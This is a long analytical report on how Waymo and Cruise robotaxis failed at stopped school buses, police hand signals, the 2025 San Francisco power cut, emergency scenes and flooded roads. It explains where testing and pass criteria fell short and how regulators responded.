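Human drivers often break this rule. They committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin ISD recorded in the 2025–26 school year, according to School Bus Fleet. In the 12 January case, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

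These totals do not show who is more careful, because Waymo's cars are only a small part of the traffic. If the cameras had recorded 5,000 violations by the time Waymo reached 24, Waymo's share would have been 0.48%. Its cars would then have broken the rule about half as often as the average vehicle if they made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but almost five times as often if they made up 0.1%. Peña's claim could have been true or false in December 2025. If the cars have had no citations since March 2026, it is probably true now, at least in Austin.

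Waymo also argued in its recall filing that the danger was limited, because a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That argument is reasonable for children in plain view but weak for a child who steps out from in front of the bus, because the sensors cannot detect that child until the last moment. The Santa Monica collision happened in much the same way.

The human average is useful for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall, but it is a poor standard for testing how they respond to stopped school buses. Many drivers who pass a stopped school bus are distracted or in a hurry. Neither reason applies to a robotaxi that has already stopped, and waiting usually takes a minute or less. A simulated run in which the car drives past an extended stop arm should therefore count as a failure, no matter how many human drivers do the same.

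## Police hand signals and traffic lights without power

Like many of the robotaxis that passed school buses, a Waymo car stopped correctly and then moved too soon on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer, then drove on and crashed. Five months earlier, a power cut had darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were able to cross intersections with dark lights, but many stood still because too many of them sent staff confirmation requests at once.

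### The crash of 8 May 2026

Waymo described a crash in its filing for recall 26E087. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary on the car news site AutoSpies, the robotaxi stopped when an officer waved for it to do so, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

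A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same event. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic at 10:01 a.m., then moved off once the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed another car into the intersection from the right. The Waymo slowed to yield but was still travelling at 8 mph when the two cars collided. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed. The month, the police directing traffic and the order of events match the recall, but the public copy of the report omits the day and the street names, and the published summaries of the recall do not name a city.

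If the two are the same crash, the report omitted that an officer had told the robotaxi to stop and that the car had lost sight of the officer. Without those facts, a reader could conclude that the car had waited for a gap, set off properly and slowed for another driver.

### Remembering a stop signal when the officer is out of view

An officer's stop signal applies until the officer changes it. Human drivers remember the signal when a passing bus blocks their view of the officer, but software retains it only if engineers have given it a way to do so. Waymo has not published how its software handles hand signals, so the explanation below is an inference from the crash.

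Suppose the software decides several times a second whether the car may go, following an officer's gesture if it detects one and otherwise applying the ordinary rules for the intersection. The car stays stopped while the officer's raised hand is in view. When a bus hides the officer, the software returns to the ordinary rules and finds the way clear, and the car sets off. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

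The software cannot store the instruction forever, because officers leave and traffic lights come back on, but a simple timer does not solve the problem either. A 12-metre bus travelling at 15 mph blocks a line of sight for about 1.8 seconds, while a slow queue could block it for half a minute. A one-second timer would expire too early in both cases, and a ten-second timer would still expire too early behind the queue. It would be safer to wait for a new signal, and to check whether the officer is still there once the traffic has passed.

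A waiting car will also predictably lose sight of the officer at times. Officers hold one stream of traffic so that another can cross. If the officer stands in the middle of the intersection, some of the crossing traffic will pass between the officer and the waiting car.

A test that keeps the officer in view cannot expose this fault, because while the gesture is visible, software behaves the same whether or not it can remember it. To expose the fault, engineers would have to send vehicles between the officer and the car and make sure the simulator did not pass the gesture to the planning software while the officer was hidden.

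The test should also fail any car that moves off without permission, even if nobody is coming. The robotaxi crashed on 8 May only because there was a second vehicle that it could not see in time. If that vehicle had not been there, Waymo would not have had to report that the robotaxi disobeyed the officer. Waymo's cars may therefore have made this mistake more often than the single reported crash suggests.

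The failure most likely occurred because Waymo's testing did not include this scenario. The car obeyed the officer at first, so Waymo had evidently developed and probably tested a response to hand signals. The recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so the fault is more likely to be in shared decision-making software than in one set of sensors.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly social, and he lists other difficult cases. A civilian might wave a car through a red light, or a police officer might direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. He expects companies to solve such problems as their cars encounter them. That may be true of less familiar police tactics, such as the rolling roadblock that a Waymo car tried to pass on a California freeway, but engineers could have found the May fault in advance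 by adding a bus to an ordinary hand-signal test.

### Six months from the crash to a complete fix

Waymo began sending out corrected software in mid-September 2026, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. AutoSpies attributes the filing's timing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

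Waymo started installing a fix within eight days of the Phoenix pole crash. The delay was longer here, perhaps because engineers had to develop a new behaviour and check that it did not leave cars stranded after an officer had gone, but Waymo has not given a reason. A spokesperson told Engadget that this recall and another filed the same day were "standard steps" in validating and refining the company's technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

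### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

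Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance before proceeding and waits at the intersection for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. During the December power cut, police took over some intersections, and a car that treated one of those as a four-way stop without checking could have driven against an officer's instructions.

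In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave these times:

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Waymo's first detections of traffic signals without power |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
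| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of cars from the streets |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo counted 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and needed outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

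Waymo noted that the total number of long stops includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that staff may not have needed to help in every case. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four of the 7,000 crossings would have included one. So even on the day the system failed, a single car sent to a dark intersection would have crossed without a long stop most of the time.

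Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, blamed the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at fully dark intersections, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may have contributed, although Waymo did not mention it. In late December the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m., about when the requests surged, and cameras have more trouble recognising an unlit signal on a dark street.

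### How confirmation requests became a queue

Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times. During a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same request within minutes, and each additional request lengthens the wait for the others.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Suppose all 70 are serving 800 cars in the blackout area, and each answer takes one minute. Together they can answer 70 requests a minute. The result then depends on how often the cars ask:

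- If each car asks once in every 20 minutes of driving, the agents receive about 40 requests a minute and can answer nearly all of them at once.
- If each car asks once in every 5 minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 160 requests a minute. A queue forms and grows until only 350 cars are still moving, because 350 cars send exactly 70 requests a minute. The other 450 are waiting, for about six and a half minutes each.

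The answer time and the request rates are invented, and the real system was more complicated. Waymo's agents also had to support cars in other cities, and Republic World (2025) put the whole fleet at more than 2,500. But the example shows how more than half the cars can stop even when the software, the staff and the quality of their answers stay the same.

Stationary cars then made the traffic worse. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Gaslamp's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that other drivers would go around one stalled Waymo but would have more trouble with several together. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

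The power cut may also have slowed the messages. A Waymo spokesperson initially blamed the size of the outage and its effect on "local connectivity". In its later CPUC filing, the company attributed the longer response times to the number of requests. If both accounts are right, the outage increased the number of requests for help and weakened the network that carried them. A test that turned off the traffic lights but kept a perfect connection would have missed this combination.

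### Delays for emergency services and disputes over the record

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delay lasted 40 minutes and held up an ambulance. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that video played at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 showed buses and fire engines stuck behind Waymo cars.

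The city's emergency managers struggled to reach Waymo for help with stalled cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, the emergency management director, told the hearing that they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

Carroll also said that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Both statements can be true, because Waymo's was only about dark signals. The obstruction on the way to the substation fire suggests that some difficulties began well before 5 p.m.

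At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It voluntarily released the number in a filing on 30 January, after the judge asked further questions. In that filing, Waymo also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC's new rules should address. That argument is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute ambulance delay, although nobody has reported that the outage caused a Waymo car to crash.

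### Testing the cars and their staff together

Waymo's cars stalled at dark intersections, a situation its engineers had considered and largely handled for a single car. The missing scenario was hundreds of cars at dark intersections with a limited number of agents to help them. Thousands of single-car tests would not have revealed the problem if an agent always answered promptly. Road mileage is also a poor guide to this risk, because a power cut can stop hundreds of cars for the same reason within an hour.

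A simulation of the queue would take much less work than a realistic simulation of driving. Its inputs would be the number of cars, how often they request help, how long agents take per request and how many agents can work at once. Engineers could double the requests, remove half the agents or slow the network to find the point at which the cars begin to stall. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had run such a test.

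The pass criterion would also need a time limit. A car that waits for confirmation looks safe on its own, but it blocks traffic if the answer takes ten minutes. The test should require the car to do something sensible when nobody replies, such as pulling over where there is room. Crossing without an answer would be riskier if an officer might be directing traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. These changes address the cause of the December queue. But the alert relies on a rise in requests, which came five hours after the first dark signals, so it might have saved only part of the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service. With fewer requests, the cars must also recognise hand-directed intersections more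 reliably by themselves.

Other emergencies could overload the remote staff for different reasons. San Francisco officials worried that stalled robotaxis might block evacuations after a major earthquake, according to The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025). Debris, damaged roads and crowds would cause problems that a power-cut marker cannot solve. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity, so the city cannot calculate how large a surge the company could handle.

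## Driverless vehicles at fire, police and ambulance scenes

Waymo's cars hindered emergency services at least three times during San Francisco's power cut, but the city's firefighters had been reporting similar trouble since 2022. At 4:06 a.m. on 5 April that year, Engine 12 was driving to a fire with its lights and siren on when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. An oncoming driverless Cruise car stopped alongside the truck, leaving the engine no way through. The engine had to wait until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved it.

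### What San Francisco's firefighters recorded

That account comes from the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports, which crews wrote for their chiefs. The table gives some of the other accounts.

| Date | Company | What happened | Delay or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2022 | Cruise | A car stopped at hoses full of water, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph | No damage |
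| 24 January 2023 | Cruise | A car stopped on a hose, between an engine and its crew | Moved 5 minutes after the crew reached its operator |
| 21 March 2023 | Waymo | A car turned left in front of a battalion chief's vehicle and stopped | About 1 minute |
| 21 March 2023 | Cruise | Two cars drove through caution tape and caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs | Dragged the wire for half a block |
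| 18 April 2023 | Cruise | A car stopped about 10 feet behind an engine at a fire | Left after about 10 minutes |
| 20 April 2023 | Cruise | A car crept towards firefighters until they put chocks against its wheel | 8 to 10 minutes to back it out |
| 25 April 2023 | Waymo | A car met a fire truck head-on in a one-lane street and stayed there | The truck had to reverse |

The trolley wire could have done far more harm, but the crew had already had the power to it switched off.

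San Francisco agencies documented at least 92 cases between late May and December 2022 in which robotaxis disrupted traffic, public transport or emergency work (Ionescu, 2023, *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car 'Mayhem' in Letter to State*). Between the start of driverless service and August 2023, the city received almost 600 reports of all kinds, and the fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to a presentation to state regulators by the fire chief and other officials (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*). Mission Local (2023) put the fire department's total at 55 by 8 August, most written since May.

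Nicholson and colleagues told the regulators that neither company had disclosed its own count of such incidents. When the city reviewed sample cases with the companies, both cited mistakes by their remote assistance staff. Cruise wrote in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of 2023. Even if all 55 fire department reports had concerned Cruise, that would be about one report per 3,000 encounters.

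The comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Cruise did not define an encounter, and its total may include every ambulance that passed in the opposite direction and did not require the robotaxi to respond. Encounters with hoses across the road are much rarer and harder to handle. The fire department's count was also probably too low, since it includes only cases that somebody wrote up. KALW (2023) reported that fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said five cases had occurred in a single week, compared with an average of about two a week over the previous six months.

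Reports increased as the fleets grew, but the rate per mile is uncertain. SFCTA gives 7 million driverless miles in San Francisco for 2022, whereas Cruise had driven only a little over 3 million there by August 2023, so SFCTA's figure probably includes cars with safety drivers. Incidents began to decline before Cruise withdrew its cars that October and kept falling afterwards, according to The San Francisco Standard's *A stalled Waymo brought Kamala Harris’ motorcade to a halt in SF*. The later decline is unsurprising, since fewer cars were on the road. The earlier decline may reflect better software, but Cruise had also cut its fleet in August after a collision with a fire engine.

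### The Cruise robotaxi and the fire engine

The collision happened at about 10:15 p.m. on 17 August 2023, at the corner of Turk and Polk Streets. The fire engine was answering a call with its lights and siren on and had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. It hit the side of the robotaxi. The passenger in the back bumped her head and went to hospital. A firefighter at the scene told CBS News that the robotaxi had not yielded.

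Cruise gave its own account the next day. Buildings close to the corner prevent both people and robotaxis from seeing far along the cross street. The software identified the siren "as soon as it was distinguishable from the background noise" and recognised the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. It had more difficulty working out the engine's path because the engine was in the oncoming lane. The car recognised the risk of a collision and braked, but too late to avoid the crash.

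Cruise did not publish the path its software predicted for the fire engine. The software may have expected vehicles to follow their lanes, as Uber's did in Tempe. An engine on the wrong side of the road is not following its lane, so such software might predict that it will stop at the red light or move back to its own side. In either case, the robotaxi would start braking only after the engine's movement contradicted the prediction.

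The robotaxi should have given more weight to the siren than to the prediction. Sound carries around corners, so a driver can often hear a fire engine before seeing it, and can slow down without knowing which street it is on. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier van scenario, a car needs 16 metres to stop from 25 mph but only about 7 from 15 mph. Cruise did not give the robotaxi's speed or say when it detected the siren, so nobody outside the company can tell whether slowing then would have prevented the crash. But InsideEVs reported that Cruise later updated its cars to slow down when they detect a siren, which suggests they had not reliably done so before.

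Simulations in which fire engines stayed in their own lane would have tested Cruise's siren detection and braking, but not the prediction that failed. Fire engines often use the oncoming lane to pass queued traffic, and Cruise's cars had encountered emergency vehicles hundreds of times a day, so Cruise could not reasonably have considered a fire engine in the oncoming lane too rare to simulate.

The same update improved how the cars recognised fire hoses and caution tape. Firefighters had reported a car driving over hoses 14 months before the collision, and the officers who reviewed that report asked a colleague, in their notes, to raise it with Cruise. The company had therefore probably known about the hose problem, at least, for more than a year.

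### Blocked ambulances and police scenes since 2024

Waymo's cars have since had similar incidents in several cities. Before the 2024 presidential election, one stalled during a U-turn in San Francisco and halted Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade until a police officer drove the car away. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over an empty hose and became stuck when the hose filled with water, according to The Austin Chronicle.

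The most serious documented case followed a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., and about eight minutes later a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes footage in which the car inches forward without clearing the way. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way and that an officer had helped. Both accounts can be true, because a car halfway through a U-turn blocks more of the street than one at the kerb.

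A few minutes later, ambulances were lining up behind four or five more Waymo cars at a nearby intersection. Firefighters and police waved the cars on, but they stayed where they were for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. They moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. According to The Austin Chronicle, an Austin police lieutenant told the city council that automated vehicles had been following traffic signals more readily than officers' directions since July 2023.

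Austin's ambulance chief, Robert Luckritz, did not believe the blocked ambulance had affected any patient, since the first crew had arrived within 57 seconds. That was partly luck. The city could reroute one ambulance because others were already there.

Reports from elsewhere are less detailed. A lawyer who tracks such cases told CBS News that a Waymo car in Atlanta had carried a passenger past emergency vehicles into an active crime scene. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* mentions another Waymo car that drove through a police standoff. Crowds also cause problems. Videos from San Francisco on 4 July 2026 show Waymo cars stuck in heavy traffic, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

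Four days later, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described cars that had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the failures a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had applied to the Cruise dragging crash, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases". He gave the companies until the end of the month to meet the agency and present solutions.

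The available records do not show whether such incidents have become more or less common per mile. Austin's public dashboard listed 248 reports of all kinds by April 2026, but the city does not verify them or adjust for mileage. NHTSA gave no count in its letter. Waymo's fleet also grew severalfold between 2024 and 2026, so more incidents would not necessarily mean a higher rate.

### Why emergency scenes are hard to simulate

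Simulated traffic mostly follows the rules of the road, but many of those rules don't apply at an emergency scene. Fire engines cross red lights and drive on the wrong side of the road, and firefighters may want a car to reverse down a one-way street. Engineers have to write each of these exceptions into the simulation, then decide which rules the robotaxi may break and who can order it to.

Orders at emergency scenes often come from people on foot who improvise. In March 2023, a San Francisco fire crew had just cleared a fallen tree when they noticed a vehicle approaching fast and shone a hand lamp to slow it down. The vehicle, a Waymo car, stopped a few feet from their engine, with a second one close behind. A library of standard police gestures would not include that lamp signal.

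Crews also park engines across lanes, lay hoses over the road and close streets with tape, which is as thin and hard to detect as the chains that Waymo's cars hit. A hose lies nearly flat when empty but becomes a rigid obstacle when filled with water, which is how the car in Austin got stuck. A simulated hose with a fixed shape could not reproduce this change.

Responders also interact directly with robotaxis. They have knocked on windows, smashed them, chocked wheels, argued with operators over the intercom and climbed into the driver's seat. Simulating this requires virtual people who change their behavior when the car does not cooperate, but in most pedestrian safety tests the virtual person only crosses the road.

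Despite these difficulties, engineers could have rebuilt the scenes in the fire department's reports one by one, on a closed track if not in simulation, with real hoses and tape. Waymo did run some tests of this kind. In December 2024, it announced that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for emergency services and confirmed in closed-course tests that its cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes (Waymo, 2024). Fifteen months later, several of its cars in Austin failed to follow such instructions for minutes.

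Missing scenarios therefore do not fully explain the failures, at least for Waymo. The tests covered the general situation, but the announcement does not describe how varied they were. A track with one officer and one robotaxi is far simpler than a bar district at 2 a.m. with a queue of cars, flashing lights and a traffic signal that contradicts the officer.

The pass criterion may also have been wrong. Drivers normally yield to a siren by pulling over and stopping, so a test could reasonably count a stop as a pass. The Cruise car that blocked Engine 12 did stop, which would have been harmless on an empty street. A better criterion would be how much longer the engine takes than in a run without the robotaxi. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that a fire can double in size in a minute, so even a short delay should count as a failure.

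Fixing one error can also make the opposite error more likely. In Austin in March 2026, cars stayed put when officers waved them on. In the May crash that led to Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, a car drove on after an officer had told it to stop. Making the software wait longer for a clear signal reduces the risk that a car drives on when told to stop, but may increase the risk that it stays put when waved on, so each version needs tests for both errors.

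### Geofences, hotlines and manual override

Cities and companies have introduced several measures for when the driving software falls short, including emergency geofences, which are temporary boundaries on the digital map that keep robotaxis out of an area. San Francisco officials asked for faster geofencing in 2023. Austin expects companies to close off the area within about 1,000 feet (305 metres) of a major scene, but on the night of the shooting Waymo closed off a much smaller area, and did so late. State law bars Texas cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, so Austin could not require Waymo to close off a larger area or act sooner.

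California rules that took effect in July 2026 let local emergency officials send a geofencing order directly to a company, which must tell its cars to leave the area within two minutes, according to the state DMV. Two minutes is ample on a clear street, where a car at 25 mph covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, but it may be too short in a traffic jam.

A geofence works best at long incidents, since nobody can draw one before the first crew arrives. Officials are also unlikely to draw one for every call, since San Francisco's busiest engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. Cars already inside the area also have to drive out, perhaps along the street that the ambulances are using. If Waymo's account of the U-turn on Nueces Street is right, the car blocked the ambulance while trying to leave. A geofence can reduce the number of robotaxis near a scene, but those that remain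 still have to respond properly to sirens and hand signals.

California's rules also require a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and a voice link in the car, both of which must connect to remote staff within 30 seconds. That is much less than the 53 minutes one San Francisco official spent on hold during the power cut. But the car may not move even if someone answers quickly. In the April 2023 case of the fire truck in the one-lane street, the Waymo operator answered "yes, I understand" when asked to move the car into a driveway, but the car did not move. A police officer directing traffic often cannot stop to make a call.

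Manual override lets a responder switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an officer on Nueces Street drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. At the San Francisco fire in April 2023, Cruise's operator took 8 to 10 minutes to back a car out. Override is therefore probably the most useful of these measures once a car is in the way, if somebody is free to use it and knows how. Several people may have to stop what they are doing to move a queue of four or five cars.

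Training helps responders handle driverless vehicles. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies, but each company has its own vehicles and procedures. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in the Phoenix area, wants one standard way to immobilise a robotaxi, open its doors and reach the company's staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

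Bryant Walker Smith raised another objection in the same article, that a company has less reason to prevent its cars from getting stranded if public employees deal with them. Austin's emergency services also received 99 calls about passengers asleep in Waymo cars during Waymo's first nine months of service there, and only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital. Waymo told SFGATE that responders had asked for manual override, and that it tries to limit use of the override and prefers its cars to move themselves.

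### Police notices and incident reports in California

California police can now issue notices for traffic violations by driverless vehicles, but the notices carry no set penalty. A human driver in the state who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle pays $490 and receives a point on their licence. Police need not send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV receives it only from the company, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

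Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what happens as a result of the notices is what matters. CBS News reported that the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars respond properly to emergency vehicles and construction zones before it lets the company back onto freeways.

Companies must also now report "immobilizations" to the DMV, including how long each lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with a scene. Together with the mileage data that the rules require, these reports could give the first reliable rates of such incidents. However, the definition covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely, so it leaves out many of the cases described here. For example, it excludes the Cruise car that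 stood behind a fire engine for ten minutes and then left by itself. The Austin stop that ended with an officer driving the car to a parking garage would have qualified if it had happened in California.

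## Robotaxis that drove into flooded roads

The Cruise car that stopped at fire hoses in 2022 and then drove over them had evidently detected an obstacle and responded wrongly. A Waymo car made a similar but more serious mistake in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 20 April 2026. It was driving without passengers on a road with a 40 mph speed limit when its software detected floodwater that the car might not be able to cross. The car slowed but drove in, and the current carried it into Salado Creek.

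San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Waymo got the car back four days later. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reported that park police let the company onto a creekside trail and that the recovery took most of the day.

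Waymo already knew that flooded roads were a danger. Another of its empty cars had got stuck in high water in San Antonio on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). GovTech mentions cars stuck in Phoenix floods with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September. As early as 2019, Waymo had named flash floods as a hazard in Arizona and described how its cars would come to a safe stop if the weather got too bad (Waymo, 2019).

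### What Waymo reported to NHTSA

Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles, covering both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. By this account, the fault was in planning rather than perception.

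The filing lists only the 20 April incident. Waymo may have left out the earlier cases because they happened on slower roads or had a different cause, but it did not explain the omission. It also left the cause field blank.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, four days after the event. In the earlier case of vehicles hitting chains and gates, the board decided on a recall about five months after the software was fixed.

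The most likely reason testing did not prevent the failure is that it used the wrong pass criterion. The software had a response to floodwater, so Waymo had probably tested that response and may have counted slowing down as a pass. After the event, Waymo reviewed flooded-road scenarios and found room for improvement, according to KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). This does not show whether Waymo had run the same scenarios before the event. A recent regression is less likely because the recalled software dates back to March 2022.

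### Why the software might slow down without stopping

Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. If cars can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 67 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 32 metres from 25 mph. At night in heavy rain, the driver may not notice a stopped car in time. This danger could explain why Waymo's software behaved differently on faster roads, although the company has not confirmed it.

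Most water on roads is shallow enough to cross, and a car that stops for all of it will block traffic in every downpour. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* describes a video of a Waymo car stopped on a main street, apparently because of water, while other drivers go around it.

The earlier rule for hard braking can be adapted to this choice. The car should stop if

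*p* × *H*(flood) > *q* × *H*(rear)

where *p* is now the probability that the water is impassable and *H*(flood) is the harm of driving into it. The right-hand side is still the expected harm of a rear-end collision. If *q* is 2% and the flood is 20 times as harmful, the car should stop once *p* exceeds 0.1%. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 2%. A lane that the software has flagged as possibly impassable should usually be above either threshold, unless the software raises the same flag for hundreds of harmless puddles.

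Slowing down makes sense for a puddle because it reduces spray and helps the tyres keep their grip. It is a poor compromise for deep water because the car still enters the flood, and if it has slowed to 10 mph, a driver behind it doing 40 mph closes on it at 30 mph. Slowing does give the car time to turn into a side street or contact remote assistance, but Waymo did not mention in its filing whether the car tried either.

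### What a simulator would have to reproduce

To simulate the whole event, engineers would need to model how the water appeared in the sensor data and how it affected the car. Waymo has not published its sensor data from the flood, so the figures here come from general physics and a hypothetical car.

Flat water reflects light like a mirror at shallow angles. Beams from a lidar sensor 2 metres above the road hit water 40 metres ahead at an angle of about 3 degrees, and about 73% of their light reflects away from the car. For water 5 metres ahead, the figure is about 11%. Water also absorbs much of the infrared light that enters it. The sensor may therefore receive nothing from the flooded area, or it may receive an echo from a wall reflected in the water and place that wall below the road. Ripples, mud and raindrops scatter more light back, so data from the same flood can change from moment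 to moment.

Waymo (2022) noted that cameras perceive reflections from wet roads. A reflection can hide the road surface, which makes it hard to tell a 5-centimetre puddle from a 50-centimetre flood.

A detailed map could help a car estimate how deep the water is. If the map records the height of the road and the software can locate the edge of the water, the depth is the difference in height between that edge and the lowest part of the road. This works for a still pool in an underpass, but less well for a creek flowing across a road, because the water's surface slopes. Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars estimate depth this way.

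Small errors in depth matter because water lifts the car as well as pushing it. Suppose the car has a mass *m* of 2,200 kilograms, a length *L* of 4.5 metres and a flat floor with an area *S* of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. When the water is a height *d* above the floor, a current of speed *v* from the side starts to move the car if

½ρ*Ldv*² > μ*g*(*m* − ρ*Sd*)

The left side is the force of the current, with a drag coefficient of 1. The right side is the remaining grip of the tyres. Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, taken as 0.4.

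| Depth of water on the road | Share of the car's weight still on its tyres | Current that moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 82% | 18 mph |
| 30 cm | 45% | 8 mph |
| 40 cm | 9% | 3 mph |

In water 20 centimetres deep, only a very fast current would move this car, but at 40 centimetres a current at walking pace would be enough. A real car has a more complicated shape and slowly fills with water, so the exact depths would differ. A simulator that models a flood only as a shiny patch of road would miss this effect.

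Waymo's own simulator can generate flooded streets. In February 2026, two months before the San Antonio event, the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It creates camera and lidar data for scenes Waymo's cars may never have encountered. One published example is a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The table compares the announcement with what the San Antonio case would require.

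| Property | Waymo's description of its simulator |
|---|---|
| Camera images of floodwater | Included |
| Lidar returns | Generated, but with no published comparison with real floodwater |
| Water depth | Not mentioned |
| Current | Not mentioned; the water in the example is stagnant |
| Buoyancy of the car | Not mentioned |
| Loss of tyre grip | Not mentioned |

Waymo may model the missing properties with other tools. It tests loss of traction on ice at closed tracks, according to Waymo (2025). But the simulated lidar data also need checking. Genie 3 learned from videos, and Waymo then trained the new model to turn that knowledge into lidar data. Videos of floods show how water looks, but not how it reflects a laser beam. If the model generates the wrong returns, for example by filling a flooded area with the neat returns of a dry road, the simulated car could miss water that a real car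 would detect, or the reverse.

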